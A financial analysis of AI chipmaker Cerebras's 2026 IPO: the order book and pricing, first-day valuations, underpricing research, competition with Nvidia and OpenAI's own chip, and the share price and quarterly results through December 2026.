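Very large models raise the same difficulty. Burke says a model with 2 trillion weights would fit on 23 wafers, but that is possible only at about 4 bits per weight. At 16 bits per weight, it would need 91 wafers.

Memory capacity will also be hard to increase. SRAM cells barely shrank between TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which Cerebras uses, and the newer 3-nanometre one, and Cerebras's processor cannot grow because it already fills the wafer. Nvidia's newer Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory beside it. 虎嗅网 therefore describes buying Cerebras shares as a bet on distillation, the training of small models to imitate large ones. On this view, Cerebras prospers if models of about 120 billion weights soon match the current leaders, and otherwise remains limited by its memory. The August launch of GPT-5.6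 Sol weakens the argument, since OpenAI did not wait for a small model to catch up, though the launch does not show that running Sol across wafers is profitable.

### Groq, Rubin and OpenAI's own chip

Before the IPO, Nvidia had responded to the demand for speed by making a $20 billion deal with Groq, whose chips also rely on fast on-chip memory. Burke calls the deal a "quasi-acquisition" because it combined technology licensing with something close to a takeover. Nvidia planned to put Groq's chips in its Vera Rubin systems, where Rubin GPUs would process prompts and the Groq chips would generate tokens.

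Burke still thought Cerebras had the better design. A Groq chip is small, so a model with 2 trillion weights would need about 2,000 of them, and moving data between them would add delay. But he considered Cerebras's software underdeveloped, and warned that the company's market would shrink considerably if Vera Rubin offered similar speed to customers who already used Nvidia's software. He expected the Vera Rubin systems to ship in 2026. In September Nvidia announced leading results for its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack in MLPerf Inference, an industry benchmark. That rack contains Rubin GPUs, so the results don't show how well the Groq chips perform.

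OpenAI has also designed an inference chip, called Jalapeño, with the chipmaker Broadcom. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, tested it for the research firm SemiAnalysis and found that, on several leading open models, it beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test. They used their own benchmark, InferenceX, but ran the tests at OpenAI's invitation and in its laboratories. Their claim does not cover Cerebras, but Jalapeño is still a threat to the company because OpenAI can use it for work that might otherwise have gone to outside suppliers, and because the first version took only about 16 months from initial hiring to a finished design.

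### The October report

Cerebras shares fell sharply at the start of October 2026 as news spread that OpenAI had chosen Nvidia's GPUs for an Ultrafast mode. 杨's article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *Cerebras涨超10%，Altman称其是OpenAI的“密切合作伙伴”*, attributes the report to CNBC and names the model as GPT-6.1 Sol.

The best first-hand source is a post on Nvidia's own blog dated 1 October, *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026). Harris names a different model, GPT-6 Astra, so either a second model was involved or someone confused the names. Harris says Astra Ultrafast runs on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the generation that includes the B200, and generates tokens up to eight times faster than Astra's Standard mode. The post quotes two OpenAI managers, Philippe Tillet and Uday Ruddarraju, confirming Nvidia's role.

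The post therefore shows that OpenAI was selling a fast version of a leading model on GPUs seven weeks after it had introduced the Ultrafast name with Cerebras. Cerebras was no longer OpenAI's only way to offer such a service. But Harris does not give the speed in tokens per second, the cost or the number of GPUs. The "8x" and "14x" figures do not show that Cerebras is nearly twice as fast, since the two models may have very different Standard speeds. The post also does not rule out a later version of Astra on Cerebras machines.

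Ruddarraju said OpenAI had used its internal models to improve the software that runs on Nvidia's GPUs, which may matter more to Cerebras in the long run than the choice of chip for one model. If AI can keep making installed GPUs faster, Cerebras's lead can shrink without Nvidia releasing a new chip. The same methods could speed up Cerebras's software, but improvements to Nvidia's would benefit far more customers.

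Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded the next day by calling Cerebras a "close partner", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Called Cerebras a 'Close Partner.' Its Stock Surged* (2026). His statement did not commit OpenAI to running any particular model on Cerebras chips. 杨 reports that Citi analysts thought it was too early to read much into the choice. They expected AI developers to launch new models on in-house chips first and move them to outside suppliers or Cerebras's cloud later. This is possible, but Nvidia's GPUs are not in-house chips for OpenAI, and Citi was a lead underwriter of the Cerebras IPO.

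### Speed and lasting demand

Two months later, on 1 December, Nvidia and Cerebras announced a multiyear collaboration in which Nvidia's GB300 racks process prompts and Cerebras's CS-3 machines generate the answers. Cerebras had agreed a similar division of work with Amazon in March. According to *Cerebras and Nvidia split the inference job* (Peddie, 2026), Cerebras software called KVPortal moves the key-value cache from one company's machines to the other's. The plan for 2027 adds Vera Rubin racks and two new Cerebras systems, the CS-4 and CS-5.

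Nvidia had its own Groq technology for generating tokens, so its willingness to work with Cerebras is good evidence that the wafer generates them unusually well. Nvidia may also want to sell GPUs for processing prompts, whoever makes the chips that generate the tokens. The companies promised more output per megawatt, but Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026) noted that they had published no benchmarks or power figures and named no customers.

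The deal also makes Cerebras less of an alternative to Nvidia. Investors who bought the shares in May to diversify now own a company whose fastest systems may need Nvidia's racks alongside them. If the combined system sells well, it will show demand for specialised chips that work with Nvidia's, a weaker result than demand for a replacement.

A speed test gives investors good evidence that a product works, but poor evidence of how long customers will pay extra for it. In a Futurum survey that Burke cites, 11.9% of organisations named Cerebras as a preferred supplier of AI chips, against 85.1% for Nvidia. Some buyers evidently value things such as familiar software more than speed, or do not need answers that fast. In its announcement, Nvidia places the joint system in the "premium range" of the market, which could be very profitable but may remain small.

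Investors would learn more from usage data than from another speed record. They would need to know how many tokens customers buy in the fast tiers, at what price, and whether those customers stay when a GPU version is available. OpenAI is in the best position to judge, since it has now offered fast modes on both kinds of hardware. It must pay for the first 750 megawatts regardless, so the clearest sign of lasting demand would be if it also took the optional capacity.

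## The order book, the offer price and the first day

Cerebras and its banks raised the offer price by more than half in nine days, from $120 on 4 May (the midpoint of the first price range) to $185 on 13 May. The shares closed at $311.07 on Nasdaq the next day.

### Nine days of bidding

The table follows the terms from launch to pricing, as given in Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems prices upsized IPO at $185* (2026).

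| Date in May 2026 | Shares offered | Price per share | Amount raised at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | 28 million | $115 to $125 | $3.2 billion to $3.5 billion |
| 11 May | 30 million | $150 to $160 | $4.5 billion to $4.8 billion |
| 13 May | 30 million | $185 | $5.55 billion |

Cerebras sold only 7% more shares than it first offered, but priced them 48% above the top of its initial range. It therefore raised nearly 60% more than its target at launch, as Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Climbs 68% After Year’s Biggest IPO* (2026) noted.

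Before the roadshow began, investors had told the banks of potential orders worth more than $10 billion, about three times what Cerebras was asking for, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Quartz's *AI chipmaker Cerebras is kicking off its IPO roadshow* (2026). Bloomberg later reported a plan to raise the price range to $125–$135, according to Quartz (2026), but the range announced on 11 May was much higher. Like the $2 billion estimate in March, the first range may have been deliberately low.

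### How orders become a price

On 5 May, Bloomberg's *Cerebras Requires Limit Orders From IPO Buyers as Demand Grows* (2026) reported that Morgan Stanley was asking large investors for limit orders. A limit order states the number of shares an investor wants and the highest price they will pay. An order without a limit doesn't commit the investor to a particular price, so the banks learn little from it about how high they can set the offer price.

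With limit orders, the banks can add up demand at each price. Suppose investors want 150 million shares at $185, 60 million at $250 and 30 million at $300. If 30 million shares are for sale, a pure auction would set the price at $300, where orders match supply. Banks running a US IPO can choose $185 instead, leave four-fifths of the orders unfilled, and decide which investors get shares. The actual Cerebras order book is private, so outsiders do not know which price would have matched orders to supply.

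### Orders for more shares than existed

By 11 May, investors had ordered more than 20 times the shares available, according to a Reuters report that Quartz cites. With 28 million shares on offer, that meant orders for more than 560 million. The whole company would have only 215 million shares after the IPO, so the orders overstated what investors wanted to own.

Investors ask for more shares than they want when they expect to receive only part of their order. In Informist's *Going for more shrs in IPO to up allotment distorts prices* (2023), Madhabi Puri Buch, then chair of India's securities regulator, described investors who want 100 shares but apply for 2,000 because they expect orders for 20 times the supply. If banks filled every order in the same proportion, the exaggeration would grow from one offering to the next. Suppose investors want twice the shares on offer and each asks for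 ten times what it wants. Orders then reach 20 times the supply and each investor gets half of what it wanted, which gives it a reason to ask for even more next time.

US banks can limit inflated orders because they choose who gets shares and know roughly how much their regular clients tend to buy. An investor who asks for too much also risks getting it if other buyers drop out. Renaissance Capital's *Oversubscribed* says underwriters know investors inflate their orders, and calls a deal "hot" when orders exceed ten times the supply. Orders for Cerebras were well past that mark, but true demand could have been three times the supply or ten times. Limit orders do not prevent inflation, since an investor can state an honest price and still exaggerate the quantity.

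The 20-fold figure also applied to the first price range of $115 to $125, according to investingLive (2026), and some of those investors would not have paid $185. David Yakobovitch, whose firm DataPower Capital had backed Cerebras months earlier, gave Morningstar the same figure after the listing. He stood to gain if the shares did well, and he may have taken the figure from the earlier report.

### The first trade

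Nasdaq opens trading in a new share with an auction, which matches as many buy and sell orders as possible at one price. The Cerebras auction set that price at $350. The shares climbed to $386.34 before closing at $311.07, according to Converge Digest. The exchange halted trading at one point because the price was moving so fast. By the close, investors who received shares in the IPO were up 68%, while those who bought in the opening auction were down 11%.

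The shares opened at $350, although some reports give a higher price. Axios, Morningstar and SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras stock jumps 68% from initial offering price* (2026) all give $350, which fits BNN Bloomberg's report, from before trading began, that the shares would open about 90% higher. investingLive put the opening price at $385, and *Cerebras CEO says AI chip demand is ‘not speculative’ as shares double* (Nolan and Goldman, 2026) reported that the shares were up more than 100% when trading opened, which would require a price above $370. The $385 figure is close to the day's high, so it probably comes from the surge soon after the opening.

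### $67 billion, $95 billion and $107 billion

Published valuations of Cerebras on its first day ranged from about $67 billion to $107 billion because they used different prices and share counts. The lower count, 215.1 million, is the number of shares in existence after the IPO, before the banks bought extra ones. The higher count, about 305 million, is implied by the reported fully diluted value of $56.4 billion at the offer price.

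| Price | 215.1 million shares | About 305 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| $185, the offer price | $39.8 billion | $56.4 billion |
| $311.07, the first close | **$66.9 billion** | **$94.8 billion** |
| $350, the first trade | $75.3 billion | **$106.7 billion** |

A valuation at a lower share price can be higher if it counts more shares. On 4 May, Quartz reported a value of $26.6 billion at $125 a share, while Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems sets terms for $3.4 billion IPO* (2026) gave $35.7 billion at $120, because only Renaissance included promised shares.

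Three items in Cerebras's final prospectus account for most of the extra 90 million shares: OpenAI's warrant for 33.4 million, employee options on 28.4 million at an average exercise price of $4.97, and staff share awards of about 15.7 million. Leaving out all the extra shares understates the company's valuation, since employees will almost certainly exercise options priced so low. Counting them all overstates it, because most of OpenAI's shares and the founders' 9 million depend on conditions that may never be met.

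A reasonable middle count includes the banks' extra shares, the Class N shares already issued, all employee options and awards, and the two parts of OpenAI's warrant that do not depend on deliveries. The total is about 277 million shares, worth $86 billion at the first close. The Miami Herald calculated that Cerebras closed at about 134 times its revenue over the past year, a multiple that matches the lower count plus the banks' extra shares.

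### Why the price stopped at $185

Large investors who follow a company closely may know better than its banks what the shares are worth. They have little reason to share good news with the banks, because doing so would raise the price they pay. *How Investment Bankers Determine the Offer Price and Allocation of New Issues* (Benveniste and Spindt, 1989) models the sale as an auction designed by banks to draw out this information. In the model, a bank rewards investors who reveal good news: it gives them more shares and raises the price by less than the news would justify.

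For example, a bank might expect to sell shares at $200 when an investor knows they are worth $300. The investor makes $1 million if it keeps quiet and receives 10,000 shares at $200, but nothing if it tells the bank and the bank then charges $300. The bank could reward the investor for telling it by charging $240 and allotting 20,000 shares, for a profit of $1.2 million. In a very popular offering, though, almost every investor has good news, and the bank cannot double everyone's allotment. More of the reward then has to come from a low price, so the most popular offerings should have the largest first-day gains.

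Hanley (1993), in *The underpricing of initial public offerings and the partial adjustment phenomenon*, found this pattern in 1,430 US IPOs from 1983 to 1987. On average, shares priced above their range gained 20.7% on the first day, those priced within it gained 10.0%, and those priced below it gained 0.6%. Good news during the roadshow had raised offer prices, but not enough to eliminate the first-day gains.

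Cerebras's offer price was 54% above $120, the middle of its first range, compared with an average of 21% for companies in Hanley's sample that priced above their range. Even so, that increase was only about a third of the total rise from $120 to the first-day close. The share was about the same for Hanley's main example, Microsoft, which went public in 1986 with a range of $16 to $19, priced at $21 and closed at $27.75.

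More recent averages are higher. *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026) reports that US companies that priced above their range between 2020 and 2025 rose 51% on average on their first day. A large jump was therefore likely once Cerebras had priced above $125, which makes its 68% gain less informative than it seemed.

Bradley and Jordan (2002), in *Partial Adjustment to Public Information and IPO Underpricing*, studied 3,325 IPOs from the 1990s and could predict 35% to 50% of the variation in first-day returns from facts that were public before the sale. This is hard to reconcile with Benveniste and Spindt's explanation, because banks should not have to reward investors for information that anyone can look up. Bradley and Jordan mainly used venture capital backing, changes to the price range, the returns on other recent IPOs, and how many shares existing owners kept for each one sold.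 Cerebras had venture backing and a raised range, its IPO followed a month of large first-day gains, and its owners kept about six shares for each one the company sold.

*Partial Adjustment to Public Information in the Pricing of IPOs*, a later study of 6,300 offerings, answers part of this objection. In its model, investors need less reward for honesty when public news is good. Once the researchers allowed for this, a rising stock market no longer predicted higher first-day returns at the top-tier banks. This helps explain why the rally in chip shares before the Cerebras IPO matters, but not why the other public facts do.

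The banks' own interests may help explain the low offer price. Ritter (2019) describes investors who overpay banks in trading commissions to improve their chances of getting shares in popular IPOs. If investors return 30 cents of each dollar of first-day profit this way, a bank that raises the offer price by a dollar loses 30 cents in commissions and gains 7 cents in fees at the typical rate. At the lower rate Cerebras paid, it would gain little more than 2 cents. There is no public evidence of such payments in the Cerebras IPO, but the lower fee made the incentive to keep the price down stronger than usual.

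### $3.8 billion left on the table

Economists call investors' first-day profit on IPO shares "money left on the table", because the company might have collected it by charging more. *Money Left on the Table in IPOs by Firm* (Ritter, 2025) calculates it by multiplying the number of shares sold, excluding the over-allotment, by the difference between the first closing price and the offer price. For Cerebras that is 30 million shares times $126.07, or $3.78 billion, about 29 times the underwriters' fee.

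In Ritter's June 2025 ranking, this would come third, after Visa in 2008 ($5.08 billion) and Airbnb in 2020 ($3.94 billion) and just ahead of the software company Snowflake in 2020 ($3.75 billion). The ranking is not adjusted for inflation and excludes some foreign companies, such as Alibaba, which left $8.3 billion on the table. Figma, which listed after Ritter's update, left about $3.0 billion, according to Olshan's *The Wall Street Journal Takes a Look at First Day Stock Pops*.

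Cerebras probably couldn't have collected the full $3.78 billion, because it would have had to sell all 30 million shares at once for $311.07 each, and buyers might not have wanted that many. At $250 a share, it would have raised an extra $1.95 billion.

Companies may also accept a lower price to get the shareholders they want. After Snowflake's debut, its chief executive, Frank Slootman, told Fortune (2020) that he had wanted large, steady institutions, which would not pay the highest price. He dismissed the first day's trading as the "frothy, opportunistic retail side". He was defending his own decision, but investors who bought at Snowflake's first close were still losing money in 2026, according to the Miami Herald.

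Managers also have less reason to object to a low offer price than the size of the sum suggests. Feldman, who owned almost 5% of Cerebras, sold none of his 10.3 million shares in the IPO. The low price cost him the equivalent of about $180 million, but over the same ten days the value of his shares rose from $1.3 billion at the top of the first range to $3.2 billion at the first close.

### Compared with 1999 and 2000

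Cerebras's first-day return was more than three times Ritter's long-run average for US IPOs and close to his averages for the height of the dot-com boom.

| Period | Average first-day return, all IPOs | Technology IPOs |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 to 2025 | 19.0% | 31.2% |
| 1999 | 71.2% | 86.7% |
| 2000 | 56.3% | 69.2% |
| 2025 | 29.3% | 33.4% |
| **Cerebras, 14 May 2026** | | **68%** |

A few very large gains raise these averages, and the median return since 1980 is only 7.0%. Established companies also tend to gain less than young ones. Since 2001 the average has been 22% for companies with annual sales of $100 million to $500 million and 13% for larger ones. Cerebras was near the border between the two groups, and its 68% gain was very unusual for a company of that size.

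Cerebras's first day does not make the spring of 2026 a repeat of 1999, when there were 476 IPOs and the average one did as well. In the first quarter of 2000 alone, 48 companies closed their first day at more than double their offer price, compared with five in all of 2025 and one in the first quarter of 2026. Cerebras traded at more than double its offer price during the day but closed at less than double.

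### Strong demand, few shares or a wrong price

Many observers took the first day as proof of strong demand. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research told SiliconANGLE that Cerebras was a viable alternative to Nvidia for inference and that the market was keen to help fund it. The offer price is better evidence than the first-day jump that investors will buy AI hardware companies other than Nvidia. Investors bought 30 million shares at $185 each, more than double the $89 price in the February round. Feldman told Nolan and Goldman that demand for AI chips was real because OpenAI and Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to meet their own demand. Even if he is right, Cerebras shares could still be overpriced.

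Scarcity is a less flattering explanation for the jump. The 30 million shares sold in the IPO were worth $9.3 billion at the first close, so investors had to hold only that much stock to support a market value of $67 billion. Nearly all the other owners were barred from selling, even if they thought $311 was too high. Outsiders who thought so would have had to borrow shares to bet against them, which is difficult when few are available. Axios reported that about 30 million more shares would become available on 15 May, which would have doubled the supply, but its figure probably included shares not due for release until June.

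If scarcity explains much of the jump, the first day is weak evidence of whether the market could absorb much larger AI listings. SpaceX was planning to sell only about 4% of the company, a smaller fraction than Cerebras sold, so scarcity could support its share price too. But investors would still have to put up $75 billion to buy the shares.

Others thought the price was wrong, either because $185 was too low or because $311 was too high. Nicholas Smith of Renaissance Capital leaned towards the second view, according to Traders Agency's *Cerebras Systems IPO*. He considered the valuation reasonable at $185, which was 5.8 times forecast sales for 2028, but quite high at the trading price, even on that forecast. Past IPOs support his caution. Charles Schwab's *Are Initial Public Offerings (IPOs) Worth It?* (2026) cites Ritter's data, in which companies valued at more than 40 times their sales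 trailed the market by 15.4% over three years, measured from the first close. Cerebras was valued at well over 40 times its sales even at the offer price, and its shares later fell.

Whether the IPO window had reopened depends partly on which price was wrong. If $185 was too low, other companies learned that they could ask for more, and their owners had a strong reason to list soon. The venture capital firm Benchmark had invested $268 million in Cerebras, and Axios valued its stake at $5.5 billion at the first close. If $311 was too high, many of the first public buyers would lose money, and losses on recent IPOs had already made investors cautious in February and March.

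## Share price and results since the listing

Cerebras shares closed at about $100 on 30 November 2026, 46% below the offer price. By then the company had raised its revenue forecast for the year twice, so disappointing sales do not explain the fall. Investors were paying much less than in May for each dollar of expected revenue.

### From $311 to $100

Cerebras shares fell on 15 May, their second day of trading. AI chip shares generally opened lower that morning, and Intel lost more than 5%, according to 每日经济新闻's *AI芯片公司Cerebras盘初跌超5%* (2026). By 18 June Cerebras was 31% below its high. Kansal (2026), in *Cloud growth to power two-thirds of Cerebras revenue in 2026*, contrasted this decline with investors' continued enthusiasm for AI infrastructure.

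Cerebras published its first quarterly report after the market closed on 23 June. Wheatley (2026), in *Shares of AI chipmaker Cerebras sink following first earnings report*, reported a 10% drop in late trading to about $202, which implies a close of about $224 that day. On 24 June the fall widened to 19% and the price dropped below $185, according to 东方财富网's *Cerebras跌幅扩大至19% 跌破IPO发行价* (2026).

The shares partly recovered over the summer. They fell again after the second-quarter results on 12 August, but Earnings Whispers (2026) still listed them at $210.05 in early September. At that price, IPO investors who still held their shares had gained 14%.

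The shares did much worse in October. They dropped at the start of the month on the news about OpenAI's fast mode, rebounded when Altman called Cerebras a close partner, and then fell again. *Cerebras Systems (NASDAQ:CBRS) Sets New 12-Month Low* (Byerly, 2026) recorded a price of about $152 on 12 October, down from $164.17 at the previous close. Ten days later, 每日经济新闻 put the loss since the listing at 40%, which implies a price of about $111 if it measured from $185.

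The shares reached their low in early November. They gained 12.7% between the closes of 6 and 11 November, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Stock Adds 12.7% but Remains About 45% Below IPO Price* (2026). That gain implies a price of about $90 on 6 November, almost exactly what private investors had paid in February.

Third-quarter results on 12 November lifted the shares by 17% or more in late trading, and InTickers' *Cerebras Systems Inc. (CBRS) Stock Analysis* listed them at $108.72 a few days later. The shares had lost that gain by the end of the month. On 1 December the partnership with Nvidia pushed them up about 26% during the day, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Cerebras shares surge 26% on Nvidia partnership* (2026). Inquisitr's *Cerebras shares jump more than 19% on multiyear AI inference deal* (2026), an article produced with AI tools, gives a price of $126.11 that morning.

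The table shows what three groups of buyers had gained or lost at each point. Prices marked "about" are calculated from reported percentages.

| Date in 2026 | Price | Bought at $185 (IPO) | Bought at $311.07 (first close) | Bought at $350 (first trade) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June, before results | about $224 | +21% | −28% | −36% |
| 24 June, late in the day | about $182 | −2% | −42% | −48% |
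| Early September | $210.05 | +14% | −32% | −40% |
| 12 October | about $152 | −18% | −51% | −56% |
| 6 November | about $90 | −51% | −71% | −74% |
| 11 November | about $102 | −45% | −67% | −71% |
| Mid-November | $108.72 | −41% | −65% | −69% |
| 30 November | about $100 | −46% | −68% | −72% |
| 1 December, morning | $126.11 | −32% | −59% | −64% |

A $10,000 investment in the opening auction was worth about $2,800 on 30 November. Investors from the February round were still up about 12%.

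In May, Cerebras seemed to have given up as much as $3.78 billion by pricing its shares too low. At the end of November, the 34.5 million shares it had sold for $6.38 billion were worth about $3.4 billion. This weakens the argument that $185 was far too low, although nobody setting the price knew what would happen in October.

Coverage of the fall mostly compared Cerebras with its own offer price and rarely with an index of chip shares. Nvidia closed on 11 November about 29% below its October peak, according to EconoTimes. If that peak was Nvidia's highest price since May, anyone who bought Nvidia on the day Cerebras listed had lost at most 29%. Buyers of Cerebras had lost 45%, 67% or 71%, depending on their purchase price. On that assumption, every group did at least 16 percentage points worse than it would have done with Nvidia. Nvidia was also an easy benchmark to beat in November, when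 it had to name an interim chief executive and faced questions about its compliance with export controls.

### Three quarterly reports

Cerebras reports revenue under standard US accounting rules and also publishes a figure it calls "core" revenue. Core revenue adds back the value of shares given to customers through warrants, which the standard rules subtract, and leaves out customers' reimbursements of data centre costs. Cerebras argues that the warrant deductions use no cash and are a poor guide to its prices, and that the reimbursements earn almost no profit and vary from quarter to quarter. Its core profit figures also leave out share-based pay.

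Percentages in the table are changes from the same quarter of 2025.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard revenue | $193.4 million (+94%) | $180.1 million (+74%) | $210.8 million (+55%) |
| Core revenue | $191.3 million (+92%) | $209.9 million (+103%) | $230.9 million (+70%) |
| Hardware, standard | $110.6 million (+59%) | $54.1 million (−23%) | $68.9 million (−29%) |
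| Cloud and other services, standard | $82.8 million (+178%) | $126.0 million (+281%) | $141.9 million (+265%) |
| Gross margin, standard | 45% | 14% | 20% |
| Net loss per share | $0.22 | $2.98 | $0.67 |
| Forecast of 2026 core revenue | $855–865 million | $880–890 million | $940–960 million |

Cerebras's first-quarter revenue beat analysts' estimate of $181 million, but its loss of 22 cents a share was worse than the 16 cents they expected. Its first forecast for 2026 was above analysts' estimate of $828 million, according to Stocktwits' *CBRS Stock Tumbles 9% After-Hours Following Mixed First-Quarter Print and Margin Warning* (2026). Investors reacted instead to the company's forecast that its core gross margin would fall from 46.5% to between 36% and 38% in the second quarter.

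Cerebras lost $450.5 million in the second quarter, compared with $14.0 million in the first. Share-based pay accounted for $377.0 million of the second-quarter loss, and most of that was a one-time cost of the IPO that the prospectus had announced. The core gross margin was 41%, better than forecast.

Cloud computing made up 67% of standard revenue in the third quarter, compared with 30% in 2025. The decline in hardware is partly due to accounting. In the second quarter, Cerebras subtracted $28.0 million for customer warrants from its hardware sales. Without that deduction, hardware revenue would have risen 17% instead of falling 23%, and the standard hardware margin would have been far higher than 1.8%. 第一财经's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026) puts third-quarter core hardware revenue at $86 million, which is 11% less than a year earlier but well above the $64.6 million analysts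 expected.

Because the warrants work as a discount, a stricter measure of revenue would keep the deduction for them and exclude reimbursed costs, which were about $16 million in the third quarter. By that measure, revenue was $189 million in the first quarter, $166 million in the second and about $195 million in the third. Third-quarter revenue was 43% higher than a year earlier, but only about 3% higher than in the first quarter.

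The gap between the two measures will last. By the end of June, Cerebras had recorded $1.13 billion of customer warrants that it had yet to subtract from revenue, up from $152.4 million six months earlier. OpenAI had probably earned its second group of shares by then, because the average price over the first 30 days was well above the required level of about $180. The later fall in the share price makes those shares worth less, but OpenAI would still keep them.

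### A beat and a miss on the same day

24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) reported that third-quarter revenue of $210.8 million narrowly missed the estimate of $214.7 million. *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026) compared the same estimate with core revenue of $230.9 million and called the result a comfortable beat.

The second comparison is the right one because the analysts were almost certainly predicting core revenue. Their figure falls inside the range of $214 million to $216 million that Cerebras forecast in August for the quarter's core revenue. Cerebras beat the estimate by about 8%.

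The standard loss of 67 cents a share was far worse than the 14-cent loss analysts expected, but it included $155.1 million of share-based pay and $36.4 million of customer warrants. By the core measure, which excludes both, Cerebras earned 12 cents a share, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026).

Cerebras's operations were still losing money, although 凤凰网's *发布利好，英伟达竞争对手，盘后暴涨超18%* (2026) described that core profit of $29.8 million as a turn from loss to profit. Wheatley gives a core operating margin of −14%, or a loss of about $32 million. Some $62 million must therefore have come from outside operations, most likely from interest on the cash raised in the IPO. Cerebras had forecast a much worse operating margin of −24%.

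The gross margin of 20%, against an estimate of 35.7%, was the weakest figure in the report. This comparison may also mix reported and core figures. Adding back the warrants alone raises the margin to about 34% of core revenue, and adding back share-based pay would raise it further. For the fourth quarter, Cerebras forecast a core gross margin of 47% to 49% and core revenue of $310 million to $330 million. Analysts had expected 42.1% and $271 million.

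Investors had more reason to respond to those forecasts than to the quarter's results. To meet the forecasts, Cerebras has to raise its core revenue by almost 40% in three months, and a third of the year's total depends on those three months.

Feldman also said he expected revenue to triple in 2027, to about $2.85 billion. Analysts were already forecasting $2.92 billion. At the end of 2025, Cerebras had expected its existing contracts to bring in $3.7 billion over 2026 and 2027, and the new forecasts for those two years add up to $3.8 billion. To meet the target, Cerebras therefore mainly has to deliver what customers, above all OpenAI, have already ordered.

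### New customers and the space to serve them

Several of the agreements Cerebras announced after the listing were with companies that sell computing to others. In July it agreed to combine its machines with AMD chips, with production due to start in the fourth quarter. Oracle plans to start offering Cerebras's inference service on its cloud in 2027. Microsoft signed an agreement in October, and Feldman expects revenue from it in the first quarter of 2027. Cognition and Lovable, which make AI coding tools, reserved cloud capacity.

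Neither Microsoft nor Cerebras gave many details of their agreement. Contracted revenue rose from $25.4 billion to $26.1 billion during the third quarter. Wheatley noted how small the increase was, which did little to ease concerns that the new deals were small. Allowing for what Cerebras delivered during the quarter, it added roughly $0.9 billion of new orders. But Microsoft signed after the quarter ended on 30 September, so the total does not include its deal. The year-end figure will be the first that can include it.

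In 2026, Cerebras had less trouble finding buyers than finding data centre space for its machines. It told analysts in June that its cloud margin would fall for a time because it was renting capacity from other companies while it built its own data centres, according to MarketBeat (2026). The standard margin on cloud and other services fell from 49% in the first quarter to 20% in the second. If renting is the main cause, the margin should recover as Cerebras moves the work into its own sites, and the fourth-quarter forecast assumes that at least some of this will happen.

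By August, Cerebras had more than 600 megawatts of data centre capacity in use or under contract for delivery by the end of 2027. By November it had 700, including sites that developers have yet to finish. If OpenAI receives 250 megawatts a year, it will need 500 by the end of 2027, leaving about 200 for other customers.

Cerebras spent $549 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. It held $8.6 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, but Feldman said in November that the company was evaluating ways to finance further growth. Selling shares at $100 would be unattractive because Cerebras would have to issue almost twice as many as in May to raise the same amount.

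### What brought the price down

Investors who bought at the first day's closing price had lost about $211 a share by 30 November. The shares fell $87 before the first quarterly report, another $14 by early September and $110 over the next three months, and no single explanation fits all three declines.

The shares lost value before 23 June with no results to prompt the fall, while most existing holders could not yet sell and AI shares were still popular. The best explanation is that a small number of eager buyers set the opening price, since such a price tends to fall once the most eager have bought. A scarcity of shares does not explain why the price later fell below $185, because large investors had agreed to pay that much for 30 million shares at once.

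Low margins are the best explanation for the drop in the share price on 24 June. Revenue and the forecast for the year both beat expectations, so the main bad news was the margin forecast, along with a slightly larger loss than analysts had predicted. Margins explain the later fall much less well, because the core margin beat its forecast in the second quarter and the shares were still far lower in November than in June.

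The dates are mostly evidence against the idea that the release of shares from lock-up caused the price to fall. The price fell below $185 on 24 June, one day before the first large release. By early September, Cerebras had released up to 98 million shares for sale, more than twice the number that could trade freely in early June, and the price was above $185 again. The last restrictions ended on 9 November, in the middle of a four-day rise in the share price.

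Three lockup releases of up to 19.4 million shares each, on 30 September, 14 October and 28 October, coincided with the steepest decline. Sales by early holders may well have made it worse. But investors had known the dates since May and could have allowed for them. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* points out that employees who kept their shares also lost money as the price fell, so at least some insiders had not rushed to sell.

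Doubts about OpenAI's use of the chips clearly moved the price at the start of October, first down and then up. They may also have had a lasting effect, because the high valuation depended partly on OpenAI taking the optional capacity too. But the shares closed at $164.17 on 9 October, a week after Altman's reassurance, and lost another $74 over the next four weeks, so something else was also affecting the price by then.

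The general fall in technology shares is the most likely explanation for Cerebras's decline in those weeks. When Cerebras dropped 5% in early trading on 22 October, Meta was down more than 6% and Amazon more than 3%. Technology shares sold off again on 4 November, the day after the US midterm elections. Cerebras lost about 38% from 9 October to 11 November, while Nvidia fell 29% from its peak. Shares in young companies with distant profits usually fall further than the market, so the general decline could also explain most of that difference. It cannot explain Cerebras's fall over the summer, because Nvidia did not peak until October, and by then Cerebras had lost about half its first-day value.

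Forecasts improved throughout this period. Between 23 June and 30 November, Cerebras's market value fell from about 59 times to about 25 times the core revenue it forecast for 2026. Even then, the shares were expensive by industry standards. BNN Bloomberg reports that they cost 53 times the profit analysts expected over the next 12 months, compared with 25 times for AMD and under 10 for Nvidia.

The 13 analysts who follow Cerebras rated it a "buy" on average, with a median price target of $207. Some of them work for banks that underwrote the listing. After the Nvidia deal, Tom O'Malley of Barclays, one of the lead underwriters, wrote that it helped disprove the view that the product was "a flash in the pan", according to Inquisitr. He expected the deal to give Cerebras access to more customers. The two companies disclosed no financial terms, so the share price rise on 1 December reflects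 what investors think the partnership might bring.

### April's warnings

Cerebras had warned investors that its margins and its gross profit in dollars would fall, and both did. Second-quarter gross profit was $25.6 million, down from $32.1 million a year earlier, although revenue rose 74%. The cost of paying staff in shares was also close to what the prospectus had indicated, so investors who read it closely could have expected the large loss reported in August.

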